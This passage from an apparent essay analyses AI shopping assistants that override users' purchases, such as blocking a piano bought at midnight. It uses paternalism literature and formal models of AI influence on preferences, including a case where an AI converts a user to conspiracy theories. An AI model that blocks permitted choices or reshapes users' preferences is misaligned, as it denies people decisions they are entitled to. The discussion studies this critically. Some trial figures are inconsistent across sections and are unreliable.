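An override can also produce the approval that seems to justify it. Sunstein imagines a woman, Mary, whose default health insurance is a cheap plan with limited coverage. She likes it and doesn't want to switch, but if the default had been an expensive plan with better coverage, she would have preferred that one.

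A randomised trial can show how common this is. Suppose the assistant stops a random half of risky purchases and lets the others through. A year later, 80% of the users it stopped are glad it did, and 80% of the others are glad they went ahead. A company that surveyed only the stopped users could report 80% approval. But the two groups are alike apart from chance, so at least 60% of users would have been glad either way (80% + 80% − 100%), and their approval is no evidence that stopping them was better.

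Sugden adds that approval may not last. A patient might agree to an operation because his doctor stressed its benefits, then read a website that stresses the risks and wish he had refused. Our user might likewise answer yes to both "are you glad you still have the $1,200?" and "do you wish you had the piano?"

*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) distinguishes being satisfied with a life from having chosen it. People can drift into a life they come to like, or choose one that turns out to be painful. If our user takes up running instead of music and enjoys it, their enjoyment doesn't show that they chose running over music.

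### When an AI can change what people want

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalise the problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. A reward function scores each event by how much a person values it. In their model, a person's reward function depends on their state of mind, which an AI's actions can change.

In one of their examples, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food. If it refuses, this override is useful by her earlier preferences but wrongful by her current ones.

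Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for such cases. Another of their examples, Bob, doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if he came to believe them he would want to see more. Showing him one scores −100 by his original preferences and +100 by his new ones. What the AI should do depends on whose preferences count:

- If each moment counts as Bob feels it at the time, three rounds of conspiracy theories score −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the AI should convert him.
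- If only his final preferences count, the AI should convert him even if there is just one round. Carroll and colleagues call this standard "carte blanche" for influence.
- If only his initial preferences count, the AI should leave him alone. But if he had started out as a believer, it should win him back whenever he began to doubt.

Of the four other standards, one is limited to the next step, another uses the preferences he would have developed without the AI, a third forbids the AI from affecting his preferences at all, and the last treats one set of preferences as correct. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

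The eighth is the most relevant to overrides, because a company can't meet it by manufacturing approval. It requires a policy to do at least as well as inaction by every set of preferences the person could come to have:

U(policy, θ) ≥ U(inaction, θ) for every state of mind θ,

where U is the expected total score. Refusing a request may look like inaction, but Carroll and colleagues mean what would have happened if the AI system had not existed. Without the assistant, our user would probably have bought the piano and been glad of it. The override therefore fails the test, and so would most others, since a single state of mind that favours the purchase is enough. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that such caution risks privileging inaction.

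### Outside measures of welfare

When people would approve of either outcome, Sunstein thinks we can't avoid "at least some kind of welfarist analysis", which means investigating directly how well people's lives are going. The assistant's owner could compare the debts, health and social lives of users the assistant stopped with those of users it allowed to proceed. If users were assigned to these groups at random, the comparison would show the average effect of the overrides on each measure, without relying on anyone's memory or mood.

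The company would still have to choose the measure. The piano adds $900 to the user's debt, but it might lead to weekly evenings playing music with friends, and no amount of data can show how many such evenings are worth $900. Rizzo and Whitman warn that policymakers who don't know people's preferences well enough to serve them will tend to substitute their own. For example, a bank might judge the override by debt, while a music shop might judge it by how often people play.

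Sunstein also suggests looking at what informed people usually select when they have to choose actively. If most users who had seen the full price and the interest still bought the piano, the company could presume that our user should have it too. But people who study the full cost may differ from those who shop at midnight.

### The argument from ignorance

Some critics of paternalism conclude that outsiders know too little to interfere. John Stuart Mill made the classic case for this in *On Liberty* (1859), in the chapter *Of the Limits to the Authority of Society over the Individual*. When the public interferes with purely personal conduct, he wrote, "the odds are that it interferes wrongly, and in the wrong place". He argued that the most ordinary person knows far more about their own feelings and circumstances than anyone else can, while society has to rely on general presumptions. Those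 presumptions may be wrong, and even when they are right, society may misapply them to individuals.

An override policy is a general presumption of this kind. Even if 60% of people who buy pianos at midnight regret it, a policy that stops them all also stops the other 40%. Mill's argument, which doesn't cover overrides that protect other people, is also a prediction about an error rate. He couldn't test it, but the assistant's owner can, at least by the regret standard. The random releases suggested that 60% of overrides were wrongful, which would support Mill, while a result of 10% would have counted against him.

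Mill also wanted people to be free to conduct "experiments in living", because people learn which ways of life are worthwhile from their own experience and that of others. Sunstein, in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, lists the related argument that people learn from their own mistakes. When the assistant stops the piano purchase, the user loses the chance to find out whether they enjoy playing. A count of regrets leaves out what someone learns by buying a piano, giving up and selling it.

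Rizzo and Whitman direct the argument at modern paternalists, who try to serve people's own preferences instead of overruling them. They take it from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that central planners could never gather the knowledge scattered among millions of individuals. According to Rizzo and Whitman, a policymaker who wants to improve people's decisions has to know:

- what people truly prefer;
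- how strongly each bias affects them;
- what they already do to control themselves, and how the policy would change that;
- how their biases interact, since one may offset another;
- whether outside help would weaken their self-control or spread their biases;
- how much all of this varies from person to person.

Suppose a user has a private rule of leaving expensive items in the basket overnight. Once the assistant starts blocking risky purchases, the user may relax the rule and try to buy things immediately. The log will then contain more impulsive attempts, which look like evidence that the user needs the assistant.

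Rizzo and Whitman (2021), in *The unsolved Hayekian knowledge problem in behavioral economics*, argue that paternalists at best learn about particular types of people in particular circumstances, which isn't enough to generalise to a varied population. This objection is weaker against a company that can ask each user what they want. An assistant that has read someone's messages for a year also has much more information about them than a legislature does. But some of what people know about themselves is tacit, so they can't tell the company about it.

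### What a planner would have to know

Manski and Sheshinski (2024), in *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality*, work out what information the best policy requires. Let u(i) be the value of option i to a person, u* the value of their best option, and P(i) the probability that they choose option i. Their expected loss from choosing badly is

Σ (u* − u(i)) × P(i), added up over all the options.

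The planner therefore needs to know how often people make each mistake and how much they lose by it. If users wrongly buy headphones 30% of the time and lose 1 unit each time, the expected loss is 0.3. If they wrongly take out a loan 5% of the time and lose 20 units each time, the expected loss is 1. A company that looked only at error rates would focus on the headphones.

A mistaken belief doesn't always lead to a mistaken choice. Suppose a purchase is worth making if the risk of regret is below 40%. A user who thinks the risk is 10% when it is 30% has badly underestimated it, but is still right to buy. An assistant that overrode people for being overconfident would stop this purchase by mistake.

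Manski and Sheshinski doubt that planners can learn enough to find the best policy. They advise planners to admit this and use decision rules designed for uncertainty.

### Letting people choose is also a policy

A planner who doesn't know how well people choose for themselves can't assume that leaving them alone is best. Manski and Sheshinski illustrate this with the Perry Preschool Project, an experiment in which 67% of children who received preschool later graduated from high school, compared with 49% of those who didn't. If every child had to be treated alike, preschool would be the better policy. But the experiment doesn't show how many children would graduate if parents decided whether to enrol them.

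At least 16% of children would graduate whether or not they attended preschool (67% + 49% − 100%). If parents chose, the graduation rate could therefore be anywhere from 16%, if they always chose wrongly, to 100%, if they always chose rightly. Compulsory preschool would give a rate of 67%, so it could do up to 33 points worse than parental choice, while parental choice could do up to 51 points worse than compulsory preschool. A planner who wants to limit the worst possible shortfall would make preschool compulsory.

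The same planner would instead let parents decide after learning that parents choose either perfectly or in a way unrelated to what suits their child. At least 49% of children would then graduate under parental choice, which could be at most 18 percentage points worse than compulsory preschool.

The earlier trial of the shopping assistant had the same gap. In that trial, 60% of users were satisfied when the assistant completed their purchases and 70% were satisfied when it stopped them. Those results are consistent with anywhere from 30% to 100% of users being satisfied if they had made the final decision themselves.

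Knowing more about a case also doesn't guarantee a better decision, which weakens Mill's argument. Manski and Sheshinski cite a 1989 review by Dawes, Faust and Meehl, which found that statistical predictions were more accurate than clinicians' judgements even when the clinicians had extra information. They caution that this research compared predictions and didn't examine which decisions best served patients' own preferences.

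The assistant's log identifies missed overrides only by the regret standard. If a user gambles away their savings and never regrets it, the log records the assistant's decision not to override them as correct, though it may have been a serious error by an outside measure of welfare.

### Errors by every standard

Some errors are clear whichever standard the company chooses. Mill himself thought it right to hold back someone about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn them, because that person doesn't want to fall into the river. An assistant that stops someone from ordering ink for the wrong printer can rely on the same reasoning. If it mistakes an asthma inhaler for an impulse purchase and blocks the order, the override is wrong whether judged by the user's choice, their considered preference, their later view or their health.

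The company could look for such cases among its 500 random releases. It could check whether each purchase fitted a budget the user had already made, ask after three months whether they regretted it, and find out whether it caused them to miss a bill. The results might look like this:

| Result | Purchases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All three measures favour the purchase | 180 | 36% |
| The measures disagree | 250 | 50% |
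| All three measures count against it | 70 | 14% |

The share of wrongful overrides could be from 36% to 86%, depending on how the company weighs the three measures, and releasing more purchases wouldn't narrow that range. Across all 50,000 overrides, that is 18,000 to 43,000 wrongful ones. The break-even point is 25,000, so whether the policy does more harm than good also depends on how the company weighs the measures. The company can still find out what the 180 purchases have in common, and stop overriding others like them, before it decides on a weighting.
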